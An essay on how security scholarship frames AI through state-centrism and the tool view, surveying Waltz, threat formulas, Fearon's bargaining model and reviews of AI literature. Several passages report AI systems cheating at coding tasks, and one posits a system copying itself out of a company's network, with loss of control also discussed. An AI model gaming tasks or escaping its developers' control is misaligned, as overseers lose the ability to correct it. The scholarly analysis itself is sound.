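# State-Centrism and the Tool Framing of AI in Security Studies

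## What do state-centrism and the tool framing of AI mean?

State-centrism and the tool framing are two assumptions that scholars of international security can bring to the study of artificial intelligence (AI). State-centrism takes states as the main units of analysis, both as the sources of threats and as what is threatened. The tool framing treats AI as an instrument whose effects reflect its user's purposes. A writer who holds both assumptions will ask which country leads in AI, what its armed forces can do with the technology and how its rivals will respond. A writer who drops either or both may ask instead about a terrorist with access to an AI model, or about a system that does harm nobody ordered. Scholars disagree about whether the assumptions help or hinder an understanding of AI's dangers, and they draw on older arguments about what security means, what a state is and how technology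 affects its users.

### The study of force

Security studies is a subfield of international relations. Walt's (1991) survey of the field, *The Renaissance of Security Studies*, defined it as "the study of the threat, use, and control of military force". Under this definition, scholars ask what makes the use of force more likely, how force affects individuals, states and societies, and which policies states adopt to prepare for, prevent or fight wars. Walt also included what he called statecraft, such as arms control, diplomacy and crisis management, because it bears directly on whether wars happen. He excluded poverty, AIDS, drug abuse and environmental hazards, which other writers wanted to include. He argued that if problems such as pollution and child abuse counted as security threats, the field would lose its intellectual coherence and the problems would become harder to solve.

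Walt observed that researchers in the field tend to study things national leaders can control, such as military doctrine, deterrence and the size of armaments, and leave aside concepts like polarity (roughly, how many great powers there are), which no leader can easily adjust. He thought this appropriate because military power is subject to political control. That reason matters a great deal when the subject is AI. Its counterpart for technology is the controllability assumption, that whoever holds a technology can direct, count, secure and dismantle it. A missile in a silo fits this assumption well enough, but it is much less clear that software choosing its own actions does.

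Security studies took shape around the problem of nuclear weapons. From 1955 to 1965, which Walt calls the field's Golden Age, its central question was how governments could make nuclear weapons serve as "instruments of policy" when firing even a few was so dangerous. That question already contains both the assumption that the users are states and the assumption that the weapons are instruments. Much of the important research came from think tanks such as the RAND Corporation, and Walt grants that their closeness to the US Defense Department may have encouraged an excessively military outlook. He also faults the early deterrence theorists for assuming a hostile aggressor and paying little attention to its motives.

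### States as the units

Kenneth Waltz developed the most fully worked-out form of state-centrism. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), he sorted explanations of war into three "images", now usually called levels of analysis. First-level explanations are based on human nature or on particular leaders, such as Napoleon. Second-level explanations concern conditions inside the state. Lenin, for example, argued that capitalist economies' need for new markets led to imperialism and to the wars it caused, and other writers blame undemocratic government. The third level is anarchy, which in this literature means the absence of any authority above states, not chaos. Under anarchy, a state that is attacked has no equivalent of the police to call and cannot be sure that anyone will help it.

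Waltz's 1959 book used all three levels. In his account, leaders and domestic politics produce policies, and anarchy is the setting in which those policies collide. But every level led back to the state. In a 1960 review, J. David Singer defended the book's lack of separate levels for social classes, pressure groups and political parties, arguing that these influenced world politics mainly through the state. Anarchy also underlies the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive preparations make others less secure and lead them to respond, so two states can both end up arming even if neither wants a war.

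Twenty years later, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz built a theory on the third level. He described the structure of a political system by three features: its ordering principle, the functions of its units and the distribution of capabilities among them. Within a country the ordering principle is hierarchy, and a court, a legislature and an army do different jobs. Among states the ordering principle is anarchy, and all states do roughly the same jobs. Each raises taxes, keeps order and defends itself, so Waltz leaves the second feature out of his analysis of international systems. He treats Luxembourg and the Soviet Union as "like units" that differ in strength, and international systems differ only in how strength is distributed among states.

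Waltz knew that real states are more complicated than this, and *The poverty of neorealism* (Ashley, 1984) quotes him as ready to "freely admit that states are in fact not unitary, purposive actors". He defended the simplification as useful, which he took to be the proper standard for a theoretical assumption. Economists can likewise explain prices by assuming that firms maximise profit, though they know that managers have mixed motives. Waltz modelled international politics on that kind of microeconomics. In his theory, international systems, like markets, arise from the "coaction of self-regarding units", and nobody designs them. Critics objected that companies and international organisations also act in world politics. He replied that a market's structure depends on its major firms, and that states are the major actors among nations and set the terms on which the rest operate. The simplification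 allowed him to explain continuity. Governments of very different kinds behave alike because those that neglect their own defence tend to suffer for it, so a theorist can account for recurring balances of power without studying every ruler.

After the Cold War, Waltz applied the same reasoning to technology. He argued that big changes in transport, communication and the means of war happen at the level of individual states and leave the system as it was. Even nuclear weapons, the greatest such change, left each state to look after itself. By this reasoning, AI would be one more capability that states have in unequal amounts. The theory would need replacing only if AI changed the system itself, for instance by placing an authority above states, or perhaps by adding actors that states could not govern.

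### Ashley's objection

Ashley objected mainly to the assumption's exemption from testing, and less to its inaccuracy. Neorealism, his name for the movement around Waltz, Robert Gilpin and others, requires a theorist to take the state's existence, boundaries, interests and capacity to decide as given. Individual neorealists concede in passing that this involves some distortion, and Gilpin even described the state as a "coalition of coalitions". Ashley complained that they still go on to write of the state as a single actor pursuing the collective good. Neorealists emphasize falsifying tests, yet they allow no finding to count against this starting point, which Ashley called "a metaphysical commitment prior to science". As an example of a hypothesis it excludes, he gave the historical claim that the image of the state as a single actor helps dominant coalitions justify their hold on power,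 which researchers could in principle test.

Ashley argued that a neorealist can recognise "the interests of humankind" only as a sum of interests that first exist inside particular states, which matters for any danger that crosses borders. The theory has no place for an interest that does not break down in this way, and Ashley concluded that neorealists take a political side whether they mean to or not. He also drew on John Ruggie's criticism that Waltz, by dropping the second feature of structure, could no longer describe how the differently organised units of medieval Europe gave way to sovereign states. If history produced the state as a unit, a theory that begins with the state cannot explain how units of another kind might appear.

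Ashley said he was writing a deliberately exaggerated polemic, and a defender of Waltz can accept part of it without giving up the theory. A theory with a false assumption may still predict well, and Ashley's argument about the status of the assumption does not show that Waltz's theory predicts badly. Ashley's argument about humankind is harder to answer. A state-centric analysis has to treat a danger to everyone as separate dangers to the United States, China and every other state, and each government may judge its own share too small to justify acting alone. The underlying question is whose security is at stake. Scholars call this the referent object, which may be a state, a population or humanity, and theorists who widen security beyond the state have made that choice explicit.

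### Technology as an instrument

The tool framing applies to AI a general view of technology that philosophers call instrumentalism, which holds that technologies are neutral means and people supply the ends. On this view, a knife can cut bread or throats, and the person using it gets the credit or blame. Technological determinists hold instead that technology develops by its own logic and that societies adapt to it, whatever they had wanted. Others reject both positions and argue that technologies shape what their users want and do without dictating events, by making some actions easy, others awkward and some unthinkable.

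Railways before the First World War illustrate how the three views differ. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe 2019) describes a prominent interpretation in which interlocking railway schedules forced European governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all, contributing to the outbreak and scale of a war that many participants entered for defensive reasons. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. An instrumentalist would point out that officers wrote the timetables and could have written different ones. A determinist would reply that once the lines and schedules existed, a general war was almost unavoidable. A proponent of the third view would focus on the planners, who after years of working with the timetables no longer saw partial mobilisation as an option and so had narrower aims in the crisis.

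The political theorist Langdon Winner went further in 1980 and argued that some artefacts require a particular kind of authority. His clearest case was the atomic bomb, which he thought needs a centralised and rigid chain of command for as long as it exists. A state that builds one has to reorganise part of itself to keep it. This is a problem for strict instrumentalism, but it fits state-centrism fairly well, since on this account the bomb reinforces the state.

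Security scholars seldom need strict instrumentalism. A writer may call AI a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, spreads through many sectors and changes how each works, and still use the tool framing by asking which state gains most from the change. The framing also allows for machines with some independence. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by choosing its own actions, may be to its user roughly what a guard dog is to its owner. The dog decides when to bark and where to run, but it is in the yard to serve the owner's purpose.

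The tool framing does not fit cases where the system's own behaviour, rather than a user's intent, explains the harm, because the system is then an independent source of danger. The boundary is not sharp. When a car's brakes fail, the car's behaviour also explains the crash, but nobody describes the brakes as a new kind of actor. The case for a separate category grows stronger as the harm depends less on a part failing and more on the system choosing a series of steps towards some end.

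### Misuse, accident and structure

By 2019, people writing about AI policy usually divided its dangers by cause into misuse and accidents. Misuse is harm that a person, group or state intentionally causes with AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention deepfakes (realistic but synthetic images, video or audio) made for political disruption, and drones used as mobile bombs. An accident is unintended harm caused by malfunction, error or unexpected interaction, and their typical case is a self-driving car that collides because it misinterpreted its surroundings. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accepted both categories but objected that each covers only the last link in a causal chain, the person who misused the system or the system that misbehaved.

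Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a structural perspective to go with the other two. Structural risk arises when a technology changes people's incentives and circumstances so that even the competent and well-meaning come under pressure to make dangerous choices. Their leading example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI made it easier to track missiles and submarines that had been safe from discovery, a government might fear losing its forces and escalate first in a crisis. AI could raise the risk of nuclear war in this way even if every AI system worked as its makers intended and none was used in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not claim to know how plausible the scenario is.

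In practice, the three perspectives lead to different recommendations. An analyst of misuse would try to change a malicious person's motives or access, while an analyst of accidents would want a more careful or competent engineer. From the structural perspective, replacing any one person would often leave the risk largely unchanged. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the situation to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may be more worth studying than the event that triggered it.

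The categories describe causes, and a single event can have several. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person in an accident that also had structural causes. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that it had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Competition between states can create similar pressures. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and this put it at an operational disadvantage.

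Structural risk fits well with state-centrism, since the security dilemma is itself a structural explanation of conflict. It fits less well with the tool framing. AI in the deterrence example has no purposes of its own, so it remains a tool. But a definition of the tool framing that traces AI's effects to its users' aims does not easily cover a war that all of those users wanted to avoid.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe define accident risk as harm from "AI systems behaving in unintended ways". *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post that builds on their work, defines it in the same words. Read literally, this definition includes loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, although Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not name it. In the literature, loss of control usually arises from misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of aims its developers or users did not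 want, and misaligned behaviour is unintended by definition.

Misalignment still fits poorly in the category of accidents. When a car misperceives its surroundings and causes harm, engineers can then take it off the road, but a system outside human control may go on acting after everyone knows that something is wrong. The remedies differ as well. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that specialists in accident risk work to make systems interpretable, so that people have some insight into how they behave, and robust, so that errors and new circumstances do not cause catastrophic failure. Interpretability would help against misalignment. Robustness alone might make things worse, because a system that pursues the wrong aim reliably is harder to stop than one that breaks down. An article in HSToday, a homeland security publication, asked analysts to look beyond accidents and misuse because AI systems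 develop their own strategies for reaching objectives, and those objectives can be badly specified or wrongly learned. Its author judged that problems of control get less attention than malicious actors and could be equally or more dangerous.

Commentators also disagree about whether calling a catastrophe an accident removes blame. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong about existential risk from AI, one commenter took the post to mean that a catastrophe could come from negligence, which is neither intended nor quite an accident. Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. If Shah is right about how people use the word, classifying loss of control as an accident does not excuse anyone.

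It is more accurate to treat loss of control as an outcome that accidents, misuse and structural pressures can all produce. Loss of control fits best under accidents, because the immediate cause is normally a system's unwanted behaviour. Competitive pressure, a structural cause, can make it more likely by leading firms or armed forces to hand over decisions before they can supervise them. Someone could also release a system deliberately, in which case misuse starts the episode and the lack of any way to stop the system prolongs it.

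### Where the two assumptions come apart

Realists tend to hold state-centrism and the tool framing together because both follow from the same view of power. *What's the matter with realism*, a critique of realist theory, explains that if military, economic and ideological power acquire international reach only when governments mobilise them as instruments of state policy, then relations between states set the pattern for international relations as a whole. A scholar who sees power this way will also see a new technology as something that states use. But the two assumptions are logically separate, since state-centrism concerns whose decisions matter and the tool framing concerns what AI is. A scholar can accept or reject each one independently, which gives four combinations.

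| | AI as a tool | AI as an independent source of danger |
|---|---|---|
| **States as the actors** | A state fires an AI-guided missile at another state | Two governments respond to an AI system that neither controls |
| **Others as the actors** | A terrorist uses AI to design a pathogen | An uncontrolled AI system harms people while no state is involved |

An AI-guided missile is a more accurate version of a weapon that security studies already covers. A government chooses the target, so the victim knows, or can hope to learn, whom to deter or negotiate with. Scholars can apply their existing theories, including the bargaining model of war, in which two sides fight because they fail to agree on a settlement that both would have preferred to war.

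The case of the terrorist's pathogen weakens state-centrism but leaves the tool framing intact. The terrorist, not a government, planned the attack and used the AI system to carry it out. An official can respond by considering motive and access, much as with explosives. A committed state-centrist will correctly add that governments still have to prevent the attack and that a state's population suffers it. The label is broad because states can be the source of a threat, the thing threatened or the body that responds. The pathogen case removes them only from the first role.

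Scholars can drop the tool framing without giving up state-centrism, for example to study two governments facing an AI system that neither controls. The governments' choices still matter a great deal, since they can share information, blame each other or try to seize the system for themselves, and the mistrust between them resembles the security dilemma. But it is unclear how deterrence would work, because threatening to retaliate against the other government does not change what the system does, and it may not be possible to threaten the system itself.

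Both assumptions fail in the last cell. Suppose a company loses control of an AI system, which then damages hospital records in several countries. No government is behind the system, and none has yet joined the response. Some state would surely step in before long, and the case would then move up a row, but the explanation of the harm would stay the same. A case's row therefore depends on whose decisions an analyst has to explain at a given moment, and its column depends on where the harm came from.

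Evidence against one of these assumptions may not count against the other. Proof that terrorists can use AI to make a pathogen would count against a narrow focus on governments, but it would give no reason to think that AI systems pursue ends of their own. If AI systems were shown to sometimes act against their users' wishes, that would weaken the tool framing without settling whether states are still the actors that matter. Placing a real attack in one of the table's four cells also requires attribution, which means establishing who or what caused it. When a hospital network goes down, the first reports may fit all four cells, and an investigator who assumes that a person or government ordered it rules out two of them before investigating.

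## Does security scholarship on AI make these two assumptions?

Much of it does, and the tool framing is the more common assumption. Scholars of strategy usually hold both. Those who study disinformation, regulation or technology companies often look beyond the state but still describe AI as a tool. Fewer writers consider AI systems as possible dangers in their own right.

These judgements rest mostly on surveys of the literature by specialists, none of whom counted articles. Bode (2024), in *AI Technologies and International Relations*, gives her own reading of the field and states no search method or rule for including a work. Bahcecik, in *Security Politics and Artificial Intelligence*, worked from a "pre-selected set of articles" and said the review was not systematic. Baele and Bukhari, in *Charting AI IR*, covered the literature in a few pages to introduce a forum of short pieces by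 different scholars. Reviews like these can show which kinds of work exist and which ones a specialist finds typical, but not what share of articles are about states.

### Where both assumptions hold

Bode finds four established themes in research on AI and international relations: the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics. The two assumptions fit the first theme best. Researchers there ask what happens when one state leads in AI, and whether the United States and China will compete for the technology in an "AI arms race". They usually assume that AI strengthens a state's armed forces and its ability to build a sphere of influence abroad. The more a state's power depends on AI, the more it loses by falling behind, so competition looks almost inevitable. Scholars of military innovation often doubt that AI brings such large advantages, but they also measure its effect by the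 military power of states.

According to Bode, strategic studies draws on both the instrumentalist and the determinist view of technology, and sees little need for new concepts. A writer can easily combine the two views by holding that states have no real choice about acquiring AI but can use it as they like once they have it. This kind of determinism implies that governments have less control over events, but it does not imply that any particular AI system is dangerous.

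Baele and Bukhari divide the literature into work on war, on international law and norms, and on strategy. Most of it is about war. They note that the first work on AI and international relations, in the early 1990s, was much broader. In all three areas, they find that AI tends to help those who are already ahead. In war, it will probably benefit mostly those who already dominate the international system. In talks about autonomous weapons, great powers with a technological edge steer the outcome, or prevent one, while much of Africa, Asia and Latin America is absent. In strategy, the concentration of AI in a few powerful states pushes smaller ones to align with Washington or Beijing. Baele and Bukhari conclude that AI seems to "accentuate existing gaps, tensions, rivalries, and tendencies", but they give no final verdict on whether it is revolutionary.

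Baele and Bukhari's conclusion that great powers will gain most from AI is partly a finding and partly a result of the question they asked. Checking which countries have the money, chips and engineers does give a reason for watching great powers. But they were asking who would gain relative to whom, so a danger that left every state worse off would hardly show up in the answer. They open with a survey of 480 AI researchers, more than a third of whom thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century on the scale of all-out nuclear war. The survey helps to justify the forum, but none of the three strands addresses how such a catastrophe might come about. One passage does describe harm that no government ordered, in which automated command systems escalate a nuclear crisis through a rapid chain of decisions. Even there, Baele and Bukhari suggest who might set off the chain,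 either a weaker state without nuclear weapons or a non-state group.

### Other actors, same tool

Research on disinformation is less state-centric. Much of it concerns campaigns by foreign governments, especially Russia's, but Bode notes that the threat can also come from groups and individuals. Someone with no special training can use publicly available software to make a convincing video of an elected leader saying something inflammatory. If anything, the tool framing is stronger in this research. Scholars define disinformation as deliberately false or misleading information, so every case involves someone who meant to deceive.

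Governance research, which includes work by lawyers, international organisations and scholars of norms, does consider harm without bad intent. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommended in 2019 that AI systems work properly and pose no unreasonable safety risks in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. Bode asks how to tell reasonable risks from unreasonable ones. The recommendation covers accidents as well as misuse, but it most readily suggests the failure of a faulty product. Bode's own research goes further. She argues that the way armed forces design and use weapons with autonomous features changes what people regard as acceptable. On her account, the tool changes its users, which strict instrumentalism rules out.

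Ethics scholars ask which tasks people should hand over to machines, and what happens to human agency, the capacity to choose and act on a choice, when they do. Bode finds these scholars the most willing to ask whether older concepts still work. She also says ethics is not the most prominent theme in international relations.

Two of the three newer themes she identifies bring in more actors. Some scholars criticise the arms-race frame because it hides opportunities for cooperation and presupposes that great powers are the actors that matter. Others study technology companies and the Global South. Companies sit on expert panels, attend summits, and own the data and computing infrastructure. Where no effective international rules exist, the people who design and use AI set the norms in practice. *Geopolitics of AI Governance* (2026), a collection by international relations scholars from the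 Center for War Studies, continues this interest in a wider range of actors. In this research, companies are serious rivals to the state because they may have more control over AI than governments do. The dispute is about who controls AI as a tool, and it leaves open what happens if nobody controls it.

### Setting general AI aside

The tool framing lasts partly because many authors limit themselves to narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, such as navigating a drone. This leaves out artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of what people can do. Bahcecik reports that security scholars broadly agree AI will change how wars are fought but distrust "alarmist" talk about robots taking over war. Authors admit to knowing less about AGI, so keeping to existing systems is defensible. But Bahcecik adds that some writers use the distinction between narrow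 AI and AGI to label critics as alarmists and to present investment in military AI as the saner course.

Bahcecik's review also includes an exception from the core of strategic studies. Kenneth Payne regards AI as only the second true revolution in strategy, after the evolution of human intelligence, because it takes strategy beyond human minds. He doubts that commanders can rely on algorithms with no notion of "good enough". On his account, a commander may get something other than what they ordered, so their intent no longer fully explains the result.

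Bhaso Ndzendze and Tshilidzi Marwala's *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories* (2023) is closer to the usual pattern. The book tests each major theory of international relations against AI. Ndzendze and Marwala point out that the systems then in use were narrow, and conclude that nobody need fear superintelligent AI replacing the traditional actors in the near future. Their chapter on realism, Waltz's tradition, measures the "AI balance of power" using each state's innovation scores, AI patents and technology exports relative to its rivals. This measure makes both assumptions because it treats AI as something that states own in different amounts.

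Arsenault (2023), reviewing Ndzendze and Marwala's book in *Review*, objected that patents differ too much in purpose and capability for a simple count to mean much. She also faulted the book for ignoring non-human agency, noting other scholars' argument that increasingly autonomous weapons and decision systems require the field to reconsider what counts as an international actor. Such a change would trouble classical realists, who trace conflict to human nature, and structural realists, who treat unitary states as nearly the only actors. Yet Arsenault praised Ndzendze and Marwala for refusing to describe AI as if it were human, and she agreed that AI could not then act independently "beyond its programmed instructions". They held much the same view of the technology in 2023 but disagreed about whether theorists should prepare for it to change.

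The view that AI systems only carry out instructions was already rather loose, since developers train modern systems on data and do not write out their behaviour line by line. Later evidence has weakened it further. In a 2025 volume discussed below, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage reported that AI systems sometimes gave programmers what the systems expected them to accept as a solution, without solving the problem, though nobody had instructed them to do this. Cheating at a coding task is a long way from becoming an actor in world politics, but it undercuts the argument that theorists can ignore a system's own behaviour.

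The *RUSI Journal*, a British defence periodical, published Bode's review alongside an exchange on whether AI requires scholars to rethink international relations. *Analytical Frameworks and the Geopolitics of AI* (Payne, Watts and colleagues, 2024) introduced the exchange. In *Why International Relations Scholars Should Approach AI with Caution*, Watts considered whether existing theories can give insight into AI's effects on geopolitics. Burton answered in *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines* that they can, since realists have the security dilemma, liberals have theories of international rules and institutions, and critical scholars can examine racial bias in data. But he thought the theories still needed work. He urged colleagues to spend as much time on computer science journals as on their own, and complained that almost nobody had studied the politics of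 data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data an AI system learns from.

Burton's confidence rests on the premise that technologies are embedded in human, social and political systems, which scholars already understand fairly well. The premise is sound for most uses of AI. It would be less useful for understanding a system that its makers had tried and failed to restrain, because knowing the makers' motives would not help anyone predict what the system would do next. Burton also treats talk of existential threats from AI as securitisation, the presentation of an issue as a grave threat in order to justify special measures. He argues that it serves political and commercial purposes, including raising money for military AI. He may well be right about who benefits, but people can also profit from warnings about a real threat.

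### The race to AGI

Work on AGI is a harder test of the tool framing because its authors cannot set AGI aside. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a volume commissioned by the think tank RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The editors let each contributor define AGI, and most definitions included some degree of autonomy. In a footnote, the editors say that stability and instability are "generally used to refer to conflict between states". They allow that AGI might upset economies and institutions without leading to such conflict.

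The volume is weak evidence of how common state-centrism is, because papers commissioned on a race between the United States and China were bound to put states first. It is better evidence of how common the tool framing is, because the commission did not require that framing.

Sarah Kreps writes mainly about states and treats companies as a complication. She worries most about miscalculation in the years before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have built and assume the worst. She therefore favours moving faster, with enough openness for governments and companies to follow one another's progress. She describes AGI as "a general-purpose engine of prediction and planning" that could forecast the effects of sanctions or a blockade, and argues that rivals who shared such simulations would misread each other less often.

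This is a strong version of the tool framing, since the instrument is meant to correct its users' mistakes. Kreps accepts that it could produce false outputs, or that leaders might treat flawed forecasts as neutral truth. She proposes shared procedures for such failures, much as air forces keep maintenance records. Although she defines AGI as capable of autonomous reasoning and planning, she does not consider whether it might slant its forecasts to serve its own goals. When she warns of "misaligned" actions, she means those of companies.

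Karl Mueller's definition of AGI gives it still more independence, because it must be able to improve itself autonomously. But in his chapter, national leaders make the decisions and AGI is what they fight over. He puts first the danger of preventive attack, in which one state bombs, hacks or sabotages another's AI programme to stop it from winning the race. He considers discouraging attackers by protecting the targets, threatening retaliation and offering reassurance.

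In a footnote, Mueller sets aside the possibility that AI could take control of military forces on a large scale and start wars independently, which he says "at least in the near term seems unlikely and avoidable". A short chapter on deterrence has to leave something out, but he gives no evidence for this judgement, and the exclusion affects his conclusions because an AI system may be impossible to threaten or reassure.

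Brundage's chapter is the clearest departure from the tool framing. His actors are companies and countries, and he argues that competition leads both to cut corners on safety. He lists four kinds of crisis: a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a conflict before people can intervene; a preemptive war; a catastrophic biological or cyber attack by a state or non-state actor; and loss of human control over an advanced AI system.

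Brundage explains that it is becoming easier to build systems that know what people want, but harder to ensure that they care. A system given the goal of advancing mathematics might copy itself out of a company's network to pursue that goal with less interference. The system's behaviour, rather than anyone's plan for it, would then explain the harm, so Brundage drops the tool framing for this kind of crisis. He still keeps much of state-centrism and looks to governments for much of the remedy. His list of possible common standards starts with human oversight of AI, because neither the United States nor China would benefit if the other lost control of its systems.

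Part of the disagreement is probably about when AGI will arrive. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and Kreps put it 15 to 30 years away. An author who expects such systems within two years has more reason to ask whether anyone can control them. The other chapters have different priorities. James Fearon worries most about individuals and small groups using AGI to make weapons of mass destruction, and Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a cartel of states and firms to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI.

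### Critics of both assumptions

The last new theme in Bode's review is technology itself. She writes that international relations has long had a "technology problem", a phrase she credits to Watts, because strategists treat technology as an important variable without saying much about what it is. Scholars influenced by science and technology studies, a field that examines how societies and technologies shape each other, reject the views that technology is a neutral tool or that it follows a course of its own. They argue that engineers bring politics into an AI system when they select its data and make design choices. Critical security scholars have long studied weapons in this way, as products of culture as well as engineering. Many critics also object that research on AI privileges a few powerful states.

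Loss of control is not among Bode's seven themes, although critical scholars might seem the most likely to write about AI systems that escape human direction. The critical work that Burton lists concerns data colonialism, the extraction of resources and racial bias. In her review, Arsenault asks about the badly treated workers who train AI systems and the market power of American technology firms. These scholars treat AI as a network of companies, workers, data and machines rather than a neutral tool, and they look for the harm in relations among the people involved.

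One likely reason is that talking about a machine's aims can understate its makers' responsibility. If a policing system discriminates because its developers chose biased records, blaming the AI is a poor explanation and excuses the developers. This caution is less useful when a system does something its developers had tried to prevent. Critics could still ask why the company released it, who profited and who had warned against it, but they would also need to explain the system's behaviour. Toni Erskine has begun to argue for such an explanation. In a summary published by the British International Studies Association (BISA), she calls on scholars to analyse an emerging "synthetic agency" in world politics.

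## How do the two assumptions put misuse, arms racing and war between states first?

Security scholars give priority to misuse, arms racing and war partly because of the models they start from. Scholars who use a model of threat or war estimate the variables in it, which in the best-known models are an adversary's strength, intentions and costs. These models can represent AI as something that makes one adversary stronger, but they have no variable for harm that an AI system does by itself.

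### Threat as capability times intent

In 1958 J. David Singer, the later reviewer of Waltz's book, published a formula for how threatening an adversary appears:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Greenhough came across the formula as a common saying while working as a defence analyst, and in *The origin of threat assessment* she traced it to Singer, who was writing about Cold War disarmament. The formula multiplies capability by intent, so a government can remove a threat by reducing either to zero. Singer proposed reducing capability by placing weapons in United Nations custody. Greenhough notes that the Cold War threat ended instead because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell. She reports that defence analysts still use the formula.

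Suppose an analyst scores capability and intent from 0 to 1 and multiplies them to estimate threat. A rival state with strong forces and moderately hostile aims might get 0.8 for capability and 0.3 for intent, for a threat of 0.24. An analyst who regards an AI system as a tool will give it 0 for intent, so its threat is zero however capable it becomes.

AI still affects the results by changing the scores of those who use it. A small terrorist group might rate 0.1 for capability and 0.9 for intent, which gives a threat of 0.09. If an AI model helps the group design a pathogen and raises its capability to 0.5, the threat becomes 0.45, almost double the rival state's. The formula therefore makes misuse very prominent, because all the danger that AI adds appears as greater capability for someone who already meant harm.

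Singer wanted his formula to explain how adversaries see each other, so its omission of earthquakes is not a flaw, but analysts can go wrong when they use this measure of hostility to rank dangers in general. Greenhough compares the formula to a common risk rating, the probability of an event multiplied by its impact, and treats threat and risk as interchangeable. They are different for AI. A system with a 2 per cent chance of a failure with an impact of 0.9 has a risk of 0.018 but no threat score. A government office would therefore list the system if it assessed risks but not if it assessed threats.

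An analyst using Singer's formula, which multiplies capability by intent, can give an AI system more than zero for intent. Someone who saw a 10 per cent chance that a system had harmful aims, and scored those aims at 0.5 if they existed, could enter 0.05 for intent. With capability at 0.9, the threat would be 0.045. A score of zero for intent therefore comes from the tool framing, and the multiplication then makes the threat zero too. Even so, "intent" is an awkward word for an AI system that does damage while pursuing a harmless-sounding goal, without ill will towards anyone. The word also encourages officials investigating an attack to look for a person or government with a motive.

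### War over future power

A government can use Singer's formula to judge whom to fear, but not to predict when fear will lead to war. To explain that, scholars often use a bargaining model by James Fearon, a contributor to the 2025 volume on the AGI race. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational states fight when war is so destructive. Both sides would do better to agree in advance on roughly the division that a war would be likely to produce. He gave two main reasons they might fail to agree. States have private information about their strength and resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, or they cannot trust each other to keep a deal.

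Preventive war, in which a state attacks now because its rival is growing stronger, is an example of a war that happens because nobody can trust a deal. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started this way. The logic is easiest to see in a model with two periods. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in each period. The riser, the state gaining strength, makes the offers, and the decliner accepts or fights. The riser would win a war with probability p1 in the first period and p2 in the second. Whoever wins a war in the first period keeps the whole prize in both. War reduces the decliner's payoff by c, and the discount factor d measures how much a second-period payoff is worth in the first period.

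If the decliner fights now, it wins with probability 1 − p1, so it can expect (1 − p1)(1 + d) − c. If it waits, the riser will offer it only 1 − p2 − c in the second period, because that is what the decliner could get by fighting then. The most the riser can do to make up for this is to give away the entire prize in the first period. So the best the decliner can hope for from peace is 1 + d(1 − p2 − c). A comparison of the two payoffs shows that it attacks when

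d(p2 − p1) > p1 + c(1 − d)

If p1 is 0.3, d is 0.9 and c is 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.31. If the riser's chance of winning will grow to 0.6, the left-hand side is 0.27 and there is peace. If it will grow to 0.8, the left-hand side is 0.45 and the decliner attacks.

| Riser's later chance of winning (p2) | Decliner's payoff from war now | Decliner's best payoff from peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
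| 0.6 | 1.23 | 1.27 | Peace |
| 0.8 | 1.23 | 1.09 | War |

The riser cannot prevent the war by promising to be generous later. Once it is stronger it will have reason to ask for more, and no authority above the two states can hold it to its word. Fearon stresses that the decliner attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the riser is stronger, not because it expects to be invaded. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. He thinks the United States had no fear of an Iraqi invasion and fought to keep Iraq from gaining bargaining power over oil.

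AI affects the outcome of this model only by changing p2. If an AI lead will raise the riser's chance from 0.6 to 0.8, the result changes from peace to war. A new alliance or a better tank with the same effect on p2 would also lead to war. The model has no variable for whether the AI system is safe, whether its makers understand it, or whether it does what the riser wants.

Small changes in the set-up move the threshold a long way, so the exact numbers mean little. Fearon's own version has no last period, and the decliner attacks when d × p2 − p1 exceeds c(1 − d)². With the same numbers, a p2 of 0.6 gives 0.24 against a threshold of 0.001, so the case that was peaceful before now ends in war. In this version a victor keeps the prize for good, but the riser still has only one period in which to compensate the decliner. Fearon thought Germany's fear of Russia's growing strength made it more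 willing to run risks in 1914, but he doubted that this fear alone caused the war.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this reasoning to AI. Some writers claim that powerful AI could give a country a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could indefinitely get what it wanted across every form of power. Patell and Guest are not sure this is possible, but they argue that other governments may be tempted to attack first if they merely believe the United States is about to gain such an advantage. A proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction builds on the same fear. Under it, states would deter bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage one another's AI projects.

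Patell and Guest point out that a rival might not know whether a decisive advantage is technically possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, or whether the United States would use one against it. Suppose the decliner in the two-period example thinks that AI will either leave it facing a p2 of 0.8 or change nothing. It attacks only if it puts the chance of the bad outcome above about 69 per cent. A government that was 80 per cent sure of each of the three conditions, assuming the earlier ones held, would be only about 51 per cent sure of all three, so it would wait.

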